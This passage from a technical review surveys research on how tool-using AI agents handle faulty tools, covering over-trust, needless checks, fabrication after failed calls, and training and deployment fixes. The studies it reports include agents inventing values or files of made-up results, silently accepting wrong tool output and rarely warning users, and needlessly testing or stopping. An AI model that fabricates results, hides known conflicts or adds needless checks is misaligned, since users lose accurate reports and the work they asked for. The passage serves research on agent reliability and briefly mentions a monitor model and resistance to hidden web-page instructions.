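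### Tests that are not worth their price

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, measured needless checks directly. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner, such as an adviser, a contractor or another program. Each scenario gives the partner's chance of success and the cost of every action. The model then makes three successive decisions, in which it may rely on the partner, run a test, help the partner or take over the work. Because all the probabilities and costs were fixed, Chu and Huang could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost at each decision.

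Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 96.9% of the 324 scenarios, while Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5%. The most informative cases are the 74 scenarios in which the model can begin by testing one of two partners or sources. A test was worth its fee in 42 of them and not in the other 32. In 17 of those 32, neither test could have lowered later costs even if it had been free.

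| Model | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Tests bought where none could help (of 17) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 15 | 2 |

Overall, the models bought a test in 48% of the cases where they should not have, and skipped it in 7% of the cases where they should have tested. In one scenario, a team working in an archive can test a junior source for 0.30 units. The test lowers later losses by only 0.046, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

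The models also chose too much protection. In one scenario, a partner works under a basic contract. The best choice is to keep that contract if the first job passes its quality check and to switch to a more expensive performance contract if it fails. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to add protection after a failure, but they started out too cautious. In 36 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the evidence or the rules behind it, Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice every time, but it chose the best action in both scenarios in only 31 pairs.

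That pattern resembles an agent that overestimates the fault rate. But the scenarios state the partner's success rates, so a model that used them would not have needed expectations from training. Either the models gave the stated rates too little weight, or they used them and then misjudged what a test was worth. Chu and Huang tried to separate these errors on 24 other scenarios by also giving the models the exact probability that the partner was in a good or bad state. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five newly wrong. Providing the exact probability alone helped these two models little, which suggests errors in weighing costs.

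The partners existed only as text, and each model ran each scenario once. The prompts also listed the test among the available actions, which may have suggested that a careful agent would use it. The results show that several current models overvalue checks when a prompt offers one, but not how often they would think to check a real tool on their own.

### Wrong results that agents accept

With real tools, or close imitations of them, agents more often trust too much than too little. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarizes documents (a sub-agent), and a program that runs code. They secretly altered the part of each tool's result that mattered to the answer and counted how often the wrong content reached the agent's final answer. They also asked each model the same questions without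 tools, to find which ones it could already answer correctly.

| Tool and type of error | Errors adopted | Errors adopted where the model had the right answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Search: invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
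| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code: number wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code: number wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Some of this trust is reasonable. The altered search results all supported the same wrong answer, and it makes sense for a model to rely on search over its memory for questions such as who holds an office today. That second reason doesn't apply to facts that never change, yet altered results still displaced correct answers about them 54% of the time. Before searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after searching.

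Agents were much better at rejecting errors that were easy to spot. They adopted 13% of wrong sums but 57% of wrong logarithms. They adopted altered numbers 56% of the time when the sign stayed the same and 15% of the time when it was flipped. In a smaller test on 90 questions, the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted 49 to 59% of plausible wrong search results.

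Agents often noticed a problem with a tool's result but used the result anyway. They tended to make more calls when results were corrupted, especially with the code tool. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. Of the code runs in which these models adopted the wrong number, they had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96%, and had written down the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across the search and code tasks, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that contained wrong content, or 1.5% excluding one model that gave warnings unusually often.

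In the code tasks, the tool multiplied every number in its output by a factor that stayed fixed for each problem. Repeating a calculation therefore returned the same wrong number, which could easily look like confirmation. Asking the tool for 1 + 1 could have exposed the error, because the answer would not have been 2.

Agents rarely rejected correct results in the same experiments. With unaltered results, six of the models gave the right answer 94.2% of the time after a search and 99.8% of the time after running code. Some of the wrong answers came from misreadings and other mistakes, so the agents rejected correct results even less often than they answered wrongly. Rejection is harder to measure for the sub-agent's summaries. The agents repeated the main claim of a correct summary only 68.1% of the time, but they may have left it out when condensing the text.

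### Prompts, labels and training against corrupted results

Yang and colleagues then tried to make agents more sceptical and measured whether the agents also began to reject correct results. Three instructions told the agent to compare results with its own knowledge, verify conflicting results with further calls, or disclose conflicts to the user. The table shows how each instruction affected accuracy when tool results were correct and the share of plausible errors that agents adopted.

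| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy with correct results | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: errors adopted | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy with correct results | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: errors adopted | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy with correct results | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
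| Code: errors adopted | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

In search, the instruction to compare lowered agents' adoption of errors by 7.8 points, but it also lowered their accuracy with correct results by 3.3 points. If adopting an error and losing a correct answer are equally harmful, the instruction helps overall only when more than about 30% of search results are wrong. The instruction to verify did not lower accuracy in this way, but it did less to stop agents from adopting wrong search results and summaries.

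Reliability labels on search results had little effect, even though the prompt told the agents to consider them. On average, agents adopted 70.3% of errors labelled as low reliability and 74.9% of those labelled as high. With numerical labels, they adopted 73.7% of errors scored 0.95 and 71.5% of those scored 0.10. Yang and colleagues labelled only corrupted results, so the experiment doesn't show whether a low label would also make agents reject correct ones.

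The most direct evidence on whether injected faults create distrust comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained three open models on search tasks with both correct and corrupted results. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers under both conditions changed accuracy with correct results by less than one point in every model. After this training, Qwen3-30B adopted errors 2.5 points less often, while GPT-OSS-20B adopted them 2.5 points more often and Gemma-4-31B 0.9 points more often. The models did not become much more sceptical or more likely to reject good results.

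After supervised training on examples of resisting corrupted tool results, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with correct results fell from 94.5% to 85.6%, and its adoption of errors rose from 68.8% to 78.6%. A distrustful agent would have adopted fewer errors, so this looks like a general loss of skill. Training on pairs of responses, with the one that didn't adopt the error marked as better, lowered adoption of errors in all three models. The largest drop was 4.7 points, in Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results also fell by 1.7 points.

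The models seem to have the information they need to spot corrupted results. A simple classifier could tell corrupted results from correct ones almost perfectly, using the models' internal activity after the code tool's first result. Yang and colleagues used the difference in this activity to push the models towards scepticism as they wrote their answers. A mild push helped Qwen3-30B, but the strongest push made all three models less accurate when the tool's results were correct.

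### Answers built on failed calls

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks involving real files and databases and a local web server, with chosen tool calls made to fail. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of the 2,100 runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated something wrong or unsupported as fact in 17.3%. The rate of fabrication, the paper's term for this last outcome, ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

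The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated 38.3% of the time when a tool returned only part of the data without warning, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission, a failure they usually reported. In one run, an agent received only half of the rows. It invented no data, but it treated those rows as complete and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

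Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in three ways to test whether the content of the result caused the fabrication. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. In 91% of runs where the fault returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the faulty call no more than once. Repeating it would have returned the same bad data, but the agents could not have known that. Every task also had another route to the answer.

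Removing the reasoning that agents wrote before each action did not change the share of correct answers, but it raised the fabrication rate to 25.6%. Telling agents never to invent values lowered the rate to 13.7%, with little effect on correct answers. This instruction helped most after explicit errors. With partial data, the fabrication rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it, because an agent that treats its data as complete does not report a gap.

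Kaynar and colleagues also added a second, stronger model to supervise the agent. In an early version, this monitor judged whether an answer was fabricated, and its 118 vetoes rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. They then had ordinary code check whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool results, and gave the agent one chance to revise. Correct answers rose to 56.3% and fabrication fell to 10.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, correct answers fell by 5.7 points and fabrication by 6.9 points. With partial data, fabrication fell only to 32.1%, because an answer calculated from incomplete rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

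### The same error, delivered differently

How an agent treats a failed call also depends on where the error message appears. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with identical error text in different positions. In their first study, when the message was inside the tool result, as it normally is, five of six models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. When the experimenters removed the failed call and restated the error in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

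That change, which removed the failed call from the conversation, had a serious side effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The model kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix, even in all 60 cases where it was explicitly told to stop. When the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note followed as a new user message, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of such cases with the ordinary format, 2% when the failed call was removed, and 100% when the note followed the failed call as a new user message.

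Woo and colleagues built the new-message format into the software that runs the model and added a sentence of advice suited to the type of error. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool failures, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. On another benchmark, scored by the final state after a long task, the change made no measurable difference. In a small test with the change, a coding agent that had no permission to fetch its data reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the change, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another, and in a third to a half of runs it wrote a file of made-up results.

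These results make it risky to interpret a low retry rate as trust or a high one as distrust, because the same weights can produce either depending on the format of the error messages. Researchers comparing a fault-trained agent with a clean-trained one therefore need to give both agents errors in the same format, which should match that of the deployed system.

### Errors in both directions

Claude Sonnet 5 bought 29 of 32 needless tests in Chu and Huang's scenarios, but adopted 59% of the search results that were plausible but wrong in the smaller test by Yang and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 bought 21 needless tests and skipped eight useful ones in Chu and Huang's scenarios, and fabricated in 19% of the runs of Kaynar and colleagues. The settings differ too much for a precise comparison, but no single level of trust fits both sets of results.

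One explanation is that these models check when checking is a visible option and accept whatever looks normal. Seven of Chu and Huang's scenarios had two versions. In one, the model could learn about a partner by buying an audit. In the other, it could learn the same thing by dividing the work so that each partner's result was visible. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven and never chose the informative division of work. A model that generally distrusted its partners would have sought the information in both versions.

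*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw that should have made the agent stop and refuse or ask. Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and stopped properly on 59.1% of the flawed ones. Some failures on sound tasks were due to inability, so agents stopped without good reason on fewer than 19.4% of sound tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the flawed tasks than on the sound ones.

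How often the models stopped correctly also depended on the kind of flaw. Among pairs where a model had handled the sound version, the average was about 76% for cases with a failed tool but only 32% for cases with conflicting evidence. In 74% of the failures where the flaw emerged during the task, the agent had received a tool result that revealed the flaw and continued anyway.

### Possible causes

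None of this evidence shows that exaggerated fault rates cause agents to trust their tools too little or too much. The comparisons that varied training disturbances used small research models. In these, for example, NoisyAgent made fewer calls and ToolRL-DR was more likely to retry. Commercial models differ from one another in too many ways to infer from their behaviour how often tools failed during their training.

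If extra calls carry no penalty, human or automated graders who prefer answers that show more verification could push a model towards needless checks by rewarding thoroughness. *CARE-PO* illustrates how much checking depends on what training favours. It tunes one version of a model for capability and another for efficiency, and in one example the capability version took four more checking steps to reach the same correct answer.

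Developers also train models to resist malicious tool content, such as a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's files elsewhere. This training is meant to teach models to ignore instructions in tool results but still use the facts. A model that learned the lesson too broadly might doubt the facts as well, but the experiments by Yang and colleagues show no sign of this, since the models rejected correct results at a low rate.

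Artificial training environments may be another cause. Many training tasks take place in simulated companies, shops or code repositories, where odd details are often deliberate. A model could learn to look for traps without learning that tools fail often, and evaluations may bring out the same habit. Chu and Huang tell the model in their prompts that the task is a simulation, and a model that suspects a trick question might run a test it would skip in ordinary work.

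Excess trust has simpler possible explanations. A model trained mostly with working tools has had little reason to question results that look normal. Some prompts also forbid questioning them, like the one in the TravelPlanner experiment that called tool outputs authoritative. Yang and colleagues note that most benchmarks for tool use assume that results are correct, so developers who train towards those benchmarks reward models for trusting their tools.

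Models trained on many silent faults should doubt plausible results, look for a second source and sometimes reject correct answers, but these models mostly do the opposite. Training on many explicit faults is harder to rule out, because it would not necessarily make agents suspicious of normal results. Still, it should not make models reluctant to retry after a temporary error, as five of the six models in the first study by Woo and colleagues were.

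## Corrections during training

Lowering the injected fault rate to a realistic level would remove the exaggeration, but also most of the agent's practice at recovery. Designers can instead keep the frequent faults and change how much each rollout counts, how much the reward penalizes a check, or what information the agent gets about the fault rate. Most of these corrections come from older work on reinforcement learning, and only hybrid training and reward penalties have been used much with agents trained on tool faults.

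### Mixing clean and faulty rollouts

Hybrid training creates a scoring problem. A rollout with injected faults is more likely to fail however well the agent acts, so comparing it with clean rollouts of the same task partly measures luck. In NoisyAgent, Chen and colleagues compare each rollout only with others run under the same conditions:

A_clean = (r − μ_clean)/σ_clean

A_noisy = (r − μ_noisy)/σ_noisy

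This is the usual group-relative score, except that μ and σ come only from the rollout's own half of the group. The advantage A sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the choices in that rollout.

Suppose a group has eight clean rollouts, six of which succeed, and eight noisy ones, two of which succeed. A success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0.

| Rollout | Advantage, one shared average | Advantage, separate averages |
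|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With separate averages for noisy and clean rollouts, succeeding despite faults counts three times as much as succeeding without them, and failing with working tools counts three times as much as failing with broken ones. With a shared average, the noisy rollouts' scores relative to that average add up to −4 and the clean ones' to +4, so training discourages much of what the agent did in the noisy half, including sensible retries. This effect cancels out over enough rollouts because it applies to good and bad choices alike, but in a single batch it adds random error, which separate averages reduce.

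Separate averages do not change how often the agent meets faults. If half of the rollouts are noisy, the agent still trains as if half of all episodes were noisy. When every clean rollout in a group succeeds, their advantages are all zero, and the agent learns only from the noisy ones. If the agent succeeds on 95% of clean attempts, this happens in about 44% of groups of 32 with 16 clean rollouts.

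Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a shared average instead in *Agent-Reflex*. Their groups contain mostly clean rollouts and a few with injected faults, and they argue that a shared average keeps the failures in training without letting them "form a contrast of their own". With so few noisy rollouts, separate averages would be unreliable. If a group had only two noisy rollouts and one succeeded, they would score +1 and −1 however difficult the faults were. Bench2Robust also uses a shared average, but its groups are split evenly between clean and noisy rollouts. None of the NoisyAgent experiments changes only the normalization, so they don't show how much it contributed.

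NoisyAgent's noise schedule depends on the gap

Δ = (success rate on clean rollouts) − (success rate on noisy rollouts)

on the same tasks. Below the threshold of 0.05, both the difficulty and the share of noisy rollouts rise, up to the cap of half. This keeps noise from increasing while it is doing serious damage, but a small gap doesn't always mean that the agent is robust. An agent that fails nearly everything also has a small gap. On the delivery tasks, the untrained 8B model did only two points worse with noise than without, which is already under the threshold. On the travel tasks it succeeded 1.75% of the time without noise, so its gap could not have reached five points under any amount of noise. A schedule that also required a minimum success rate on clean rollouts would avoid raising the noise for an agent that has yet to learn the task.

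### Charging for steps and repeats

An agent has no reason to skip a free check, but in Bench2Robust Chen and colleagues put a price on extra calls through two penalties in the reward. A completed task earns

R = eff × rep

where

eff = max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, turns − 12))

and rep is 1 normally, 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times, and 0 if it makes it four times. A failed task earns 0.3 × rep × (the share of required actions that the agent got right), with no charge for length.

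Suppose an agent completes a return in 12 turns and earns a reward of 1.00. If it rereads the order once before acting, it takes 13 turns and earns 0.98. If the return had needed only ten turns, the agent could have reread the order twice without losing any reward. The untrained 4B model averaged 11.9 steps on clean tasks, so many of its checks would not have lowered its reward. Episodes stop at 25 steps, so the discount takes away at most 0.26 and never reaches the floor of 0.3.

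After the free turns, each check carries a penalty of 0.02. If a failed task earns 0.15 in partial credit, a perfect check that prevents a failure saves about 0.85, so by the break-even formula it is worth making when the chance of a fatal error is above 0.02/0.85, or 2.4%. Across the clean and injected halves of Bench2Robust's training, ignoring its caps and blocked tools, about 8% of normal-looking results are silently wrong. If most of those errors would ruin the task, the exaggerated fault rate makes checking worthwhile in training despite the penalty. The penalty is sensible for deployment, where checking would not be worthwhile at a 1% error rate.

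Raising the penalty for checking in proportion to the exaggerated fault rate doesn't work either. In the earlier example, the penalty is 1 for a check and 20 for a missed fault. To make an agent trained at a 40% fault rate treat ordinary results as it should at the real rate of 1%, the designer could multiply the penalty for a check by 40. But the agent would then incur a penalty of 40 to avoid one of 20, so it would never check anything, even the odd-looking price that has a 9% chance of being wrong in real use and deserves a check. A higher penalty lowers the value of every check equally, while a lower fault rate mainly affects checks on unsuspicious results.

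Normalization also changes how much the turn penalty affects training. In a group with ten successes and six failures that each receive 0.15, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.41, so one extra turn changes the advantage by 0.05, while the difference between success and failure is about 2.1. The penalty should have more effect when all 16 rollouts succeed, since only their lengths differ, but Bench2Robust skips groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.01. If some rollouts take 12 turns and the others 13, the standard deviation reaches 0.01 only when the group splits exactly in half. Training therefore usually ignores a single needless check when every rollout succeeds, even though the check would be easiest to detect in those groups.

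The penalty for repeated calls could discourage useful retries. Bench2Robust allows two random faults in a row on one tool, so a third identical call may be the first to succeed. The penalty also counts failed calls, so the agent would lose half its reward for completing the task this way. But an agent that distrusts a result can check it with a different tool without triggering this penalty. Chen and colleagues intend the two penalties to limit excessive retrying against real services, but they didn't train a version without them, so the penalties' effect is unknown.

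### Weighting rollouts by how likely they are in use

Importance weighting corrects the fault rate directly. It multiplies each outcome by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. For an agent trained with 40% of calls failing and used where 1% fail, the weights are:

- **Clean call:** 0.99/0.60 = 1.65
- **Faulty call:** 0.01/0.40 = 0.025

The average weight is 0.60 × 1.65 + 0.40 × 0.025 = 1, so the weighting changes the balance between outcomes without increasing the total weight. If a missed fault carries a penalty of 20, an agent that never checks loses an average of 8 per call in training. After weighting, the average loss is 0.40 × 0.025 × 20 = 0.2, the same as at a 1% fault rate.

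The trouble starts when the reward arrives only at the end of an episode. The weight of the episode is then the product of the weights of all its calls. For ten independent calls, the weights look like this:

| Faults in the episode | Share of training episodes | Weight of each episode | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 150 | 90.4% |
| One | 4.0% | 2.3 | 9.1% |
| Two or more | 95.4% | 0.034 or less | 0.4% |

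Almost all the weight falls on the few episodes that happened to have few or no faults. The standard way to measure the loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give about the same precision. The average squared weight per call is 0.60 × 1.65² + 0.40 × 0.025² ≈ 1.634. Over ten calls it is 1.634¹⁰ ≈ 135, so the effective sample size is about 1/135 of the real one. A batch of 256 rollouts would have an effective sample size of about two.

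Hybrid training solves much of this problem, because the clean half supplies plenty of the fault-free episodes that matter most in deployment. If half of the episodes are clean and the weights reflect the whole mixture, the effective sample size rises to about 49% of the actual number of episodes. But nearly half of all episodes still contain two or more faults and get almost no weight. Injecting faults on 10% of calls in the noisy half, instead of 40%, would raise the effective sample size to about 80% and the share of episodes with exactly one fault from 2% to 19%. A moderate fault rate is therefore better for designers who plan to weight whole episodes.

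Weighting must also reduce the credit for each recovery, since recoveries matter less often in real use, but the agent still gets a larger and more varied sample of them. The correction depends on knowing the fault rate in deployment. Dong and colleagues ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 (14%) were errors. That share can't simply replace the 1% in the formula, because a log of returned errors can include the agent's own bad calls and doesn't count silent faults.

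### Correcting value estimates

Some training methods learn a value estimate, which predicts future reward from the agent's current position, and update it after every step. These methods can apply each step's weight separately instead of multiplying ten weights together. With the weights above, the effective sample size for a single call is about 61% of the actual number of samples.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) developed a method of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They assume that rare events occur independently of what the agent does, with a known true probability ε, and that the simulator can produce them with a different probability ε̂. The method weights each update by ε/ε̂ after a rare event and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise. It also adjusts ε̂ during learning so that rare events appear in proportion to their contribution to the value estimate.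 Harmful events therefore appear more often in simulation than harmless ones that are equally likely in reality.

They first tested it on random ten-state systems with an added rare event that occurred with a probability of 0.001 per step. They gave a standard learning method 2,300 ordinary steps for every step of their own, and its estimates were still less accurate over 70 runs. In a second test, they estimated the long-term value of a simple policy for running a telecommunications network between ten cities, where each link failed about once every four years. Their method came to simulate a failure of each link about every 54 days, 27 times as often, and reached a stable estimate much sooner than the standard method. On longer runs both methods reached the same value, so exaggerating the failures had not biased the estimate.

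These experiments only estimated the value of fixed policies. In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) extended the idea to training by improving the policy and the sampling of rare events together. They prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, and in their experiments it learned better and faster than a standard baseline.

Both methods need adapting for tool-using agents. The group-based training in NoisyAgent and Bench2Robust has no value estimate to correct, because it compares complete rollouts. Some faults, such as a rate limit triggered by the agent's own traffic, also violate the assumption that faults are independent of the agent's actions. Silent faults are harder still, because the agent must decide whether to check a result without knowing whether a fault has already occurred. Weighting only the calls after that decision would leave the hidden fault at its exaggerated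 rate.

### Practising on rare events without expecting them

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues address this hidden uncertainty in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022). Their example is a self-driving car that trains on icy roads far more often than it will meet them, and then drives slowly in good weather because it expects ice. "Aleatoric" refers to chance that the agent cannot resolve from what it has seen. They show that exaggerating a condition changes the best policy only where such uncertainty remains, provided that training still includes every real condition. If the car can detect the ice, it doesn't matter how common ice was in training. The same distinction applies to explicit faults, which the agent can see, and silent ones, which it can't.

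SAMPLR lets a curriculum (a program that picks the training conditions) choose any number of icy roads. At each step, a second simulator copies the state of the first and randomly resets the ice the driver can't see, using the real probability of ice given everything the driver has experienced so far. The driver learns from what happens in the second simulator, so it practises in unusual situations but learns to act on real-life odds.

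In the first experiment, an agent crossed up to eight rooms and then chose between an apple and a banana. The apple was correct 70% of the time and gave a reward of 3, while the banana was correct 30% of the time and gave a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana was better, averaging 3.0 against 2.1 for always choosing the apple. An uncorrected curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its agents did worst. Agents trained without a curriculum levelled off at about 1.0. Agents did best when the curriculum chose the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at its real frequency. In this task, that simple fix is equivalent to SAMPLR because the fruit matters only at the last step.

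The second experiment used a racing game with invisible ice, which in realistic conditions covered about 6% of the track on average. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and tested them on Formula 1 tracks they had not seen. The table gives average scores.

| Ice in the test | No curriculum | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its real rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
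| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of track | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of track | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of track | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of track | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR's agents met more ice in training than the other agents, drove better on very icy tracks, and performed no measurably worse in realistic conditions. But the uncorrected curriculum happened to produce too little ice, so the experiment doesn't show that uncorrected exaggeration makes drivers too cautious. The second simulator also matched the physics and the real probability of ice exactly.

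For a tool-using agent, the equivalent would be to redraw whether a normal-looking result is wrong each time the agent decides to trust or check it, using the deployment fault rate adjusted for any clues in the result. This is practical only if the software can save and restore the state of the simulated tools. Dong and colleagues already do this for another purpose. When an agent makes a mistake in a simulation with faulty tools, they restore the state from just before the mistake, give the model a written hint, and let it continue. If the agent then succeeds, they remove the hint and train on the continuation.

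Examples of this kind offer another way to teach the model what to do once something has gone wrong without teaching it to expect faults, since it doesn't have to go through thousands of fault-filled episodes. This should work well for explicit faults, but a training set full of silent faults, where results look normal but turn out to be wrong, could still make the model suspicious. Dong and colleagues combine these examples with noisy reinforcement learning, so their overall scores don't show what the examples would do alone.

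### Varying the rate or stating it

An agent can also learn to behave differently at different fault rates. The designer draws a new rate for each episode and either tells the agent the rate or lets it infer the rate from the results. Many of the draws should be close to zero. If the logarithm of the rate is uniform between 0.1% and 40%, about 38% of episodes have a rate below 1%, but the average rate is 6.7%, which gives the agent plenty of practice handling faults.

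Without a stated fault rate, the agent has to recognize a reliable tool from its record, as in the earlier Beta example. Bench2Robust makes this harder because its clean rollouts have no faults, so a single timeout proves that a rollout is injected, and no number of good results afterward can change that conclusion. Suppose instead that the clean half had timeouts and other explicit faults on 2% of calls. After a timeout on the first call, an ideal learner would put the chance of being in an injected rollout at 93%. After 13 more normal-looking results, the chance that the latest one was wrong would fall below the 5% break-even rate. A few ordinary faults in the "clean" rollouts could therefore teach the agent that one timeout doesn't make every later result suspect.

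Telling the agent the rate removes the need for this inference, but the agent has to learn to use the number. The closest test in language agents is *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026). In one of its tasks, an agent had to load a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the columns. The agent could test a property of the file first or run its code straight away. Every test and every run reduced the final reward, so the best choice depended on how predictable the format was. A small separate model estimated the probability of each format from the file's name, and the agent received these estimates in its prompt.

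Ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach agents to adapt their testing to the probabilities, even though file names were linked to formats in the training data. Agents did better when given estimates of the probabilities, and better still when trained with those estimates in the prompt. The benefit shrank gradually as the estimates became less accurate, but noisy estimates still helped. In a simpler puzzle about finding a prize in several boxes, an 8B model could follow the best strategy when given the probabilities.

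This suggests that training with a stated fault rate could work, but the hidden facts in these experiments were properties of the task, not tool faults. A test always revealed the true format, while a check on a faulty tool may return the same wrong answer. Bench2Robust's recovery hints give the model probabilities during training, but these describe how often episodes recovered after each type of error, not how often each tool fails. None of these projects tested whether an agent can learn to adjust its checking to a stated fault rate that varies between episodes. Wu and colleagues used a fixed rate for each copy of their model, and neither NoisyAgent nor Bench2Robust stated a varying rate.

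Such training would also need to penalize checks, or the agent could ignore the stated fault rate and check everything. The stated rate should be slightly wrong in some episodes, because an agent that has only seen exact rates has no reason to override one when a tool starts failing more often than its documentation suggests.

### Finishing at realistic rates

A designer could instead train on frequent faults first and end with a phase in which faults are as rare as in deployment. The agent would first learn to recover from faults, then learn to expect them less often. By contrast, NoisyAgent and Bench2Robust end training under some of their least realistic conditions. No one seems to have tested a realistic final phase directly in language agents.

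Rough arithmetic suggests that a short final phase might stop an agent from checking everything but would be slow to remove the occasional needless check. The estimate assumes Bench2Robust's penalty of 0.02 per extra turn, a 1% chance that a result is wrong, and a loss of 0.85 when the agent misses an error. Each needless check then lowers the reward by about 0.012 on average. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, it takes about 2,400 rollouts with the check and 2,400 without it for the difference to equal its own standard error. Ten such checks in every episode lower the reward by about 0.12, and the same comparison then takes only about 24 rollouts of each kind.

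If faults are rare in training, the agent may forget how to recover from them, because recovery is seldom reinforced and updates made for other reasons can alter the same weights. Mehta and colleagues saw a robot policy lose good behaviour it had learned earlier in training, although for a different reason.

Many training methods penalize a model for moving too far from a reference model, and a designer could use the fault-trained agent as the reference. This would protect the agent's fault handling less than it seems to. For example, the penalty in the formula that Dong and colleagues use compares the two models only in situations that occur in the current rollouts. If no rollout contains an expired credential, the penalty does nothing to preserve the agent's response to one.

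The final phase should therefore keep some rollouts with injected faults, weighted by importance so that they don't distort the agent's expectations. The designer also needs to measure recovery throughout the phase. Chen and colleagues tested NoisyAgent every five training steps, both with and without noise. The same tests could show when needless calls stop falling or success with faulty tools starts to drop, either of which would be a reason to end the phase.

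## Corrections at deployment

Developers often deploy an agent they cannot retrain, because another company trained it or another training run costs too much. They can still change what information the agent receives, how other software scores its tool results, and which decisions it makes. Many current agents accept wrong results too readily, so developers should measure an agent's caution before trying to reduce it.

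### Diagnosis by paired clean runs

The direct test is to run the agent and a counterpart trained without faults on the same tasks, with working tools and all else equal. Usually only the developer who trained the agent has such a counterpart. Anyone else can use the model from before fault training, but that comparison also includes everything else the training changed.

The number of calls per completed task measures how much work extra caution adds. Tasks vary a lot in length, so the two agents should be compared task by task. If the difference in calls per task has a standard deviation of three, about 280 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a call.

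The share of checks that changed an outcome shows whether the extra calls were useful. To measure it, the developer saves the state of a task just before a check, then runs the agent from there several times with the check and several times without it. When every tool works, a check can catch only the agent's own mistakes. Suppose 3% of checks rescue a task in that case. If 1% of tool results are wrong in actual use and the checks catch them all, about 4% of checks would rescue a task, which is below the 5% break-even rate in the earlier example. If instead 6% of checks rescue a task even when every tool works, they are worth making however reliable the tools are.

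In a clean run, every result is correct for the call the agent made, so rejections of correct results are easy to score. But a small test can't rule them out. If the agent rejects none of 300 results, its true rejection rate could still be as high as about 1%.

A clean run can also miss caution that starts only after an error, a predicted side effect of hybrid training. To test for this, the developer can repeat the tasks with a single timeout on an early read-only call and count the checks that follow. The developer can also rerun the tasks with a neutral prompt, since a request for maximum certainty can cause extra checks by itself.

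### Correcting the base rate

Some systems use a separate detector to estimate the probability that a tool result is wrong. If the detector learned from data with exaggerated fault rates, its estimates will be too high in ordinary use, but developers can correct them without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe the correction for any classifier trained on an artificial mix of classes, such as a medical test developed on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p):

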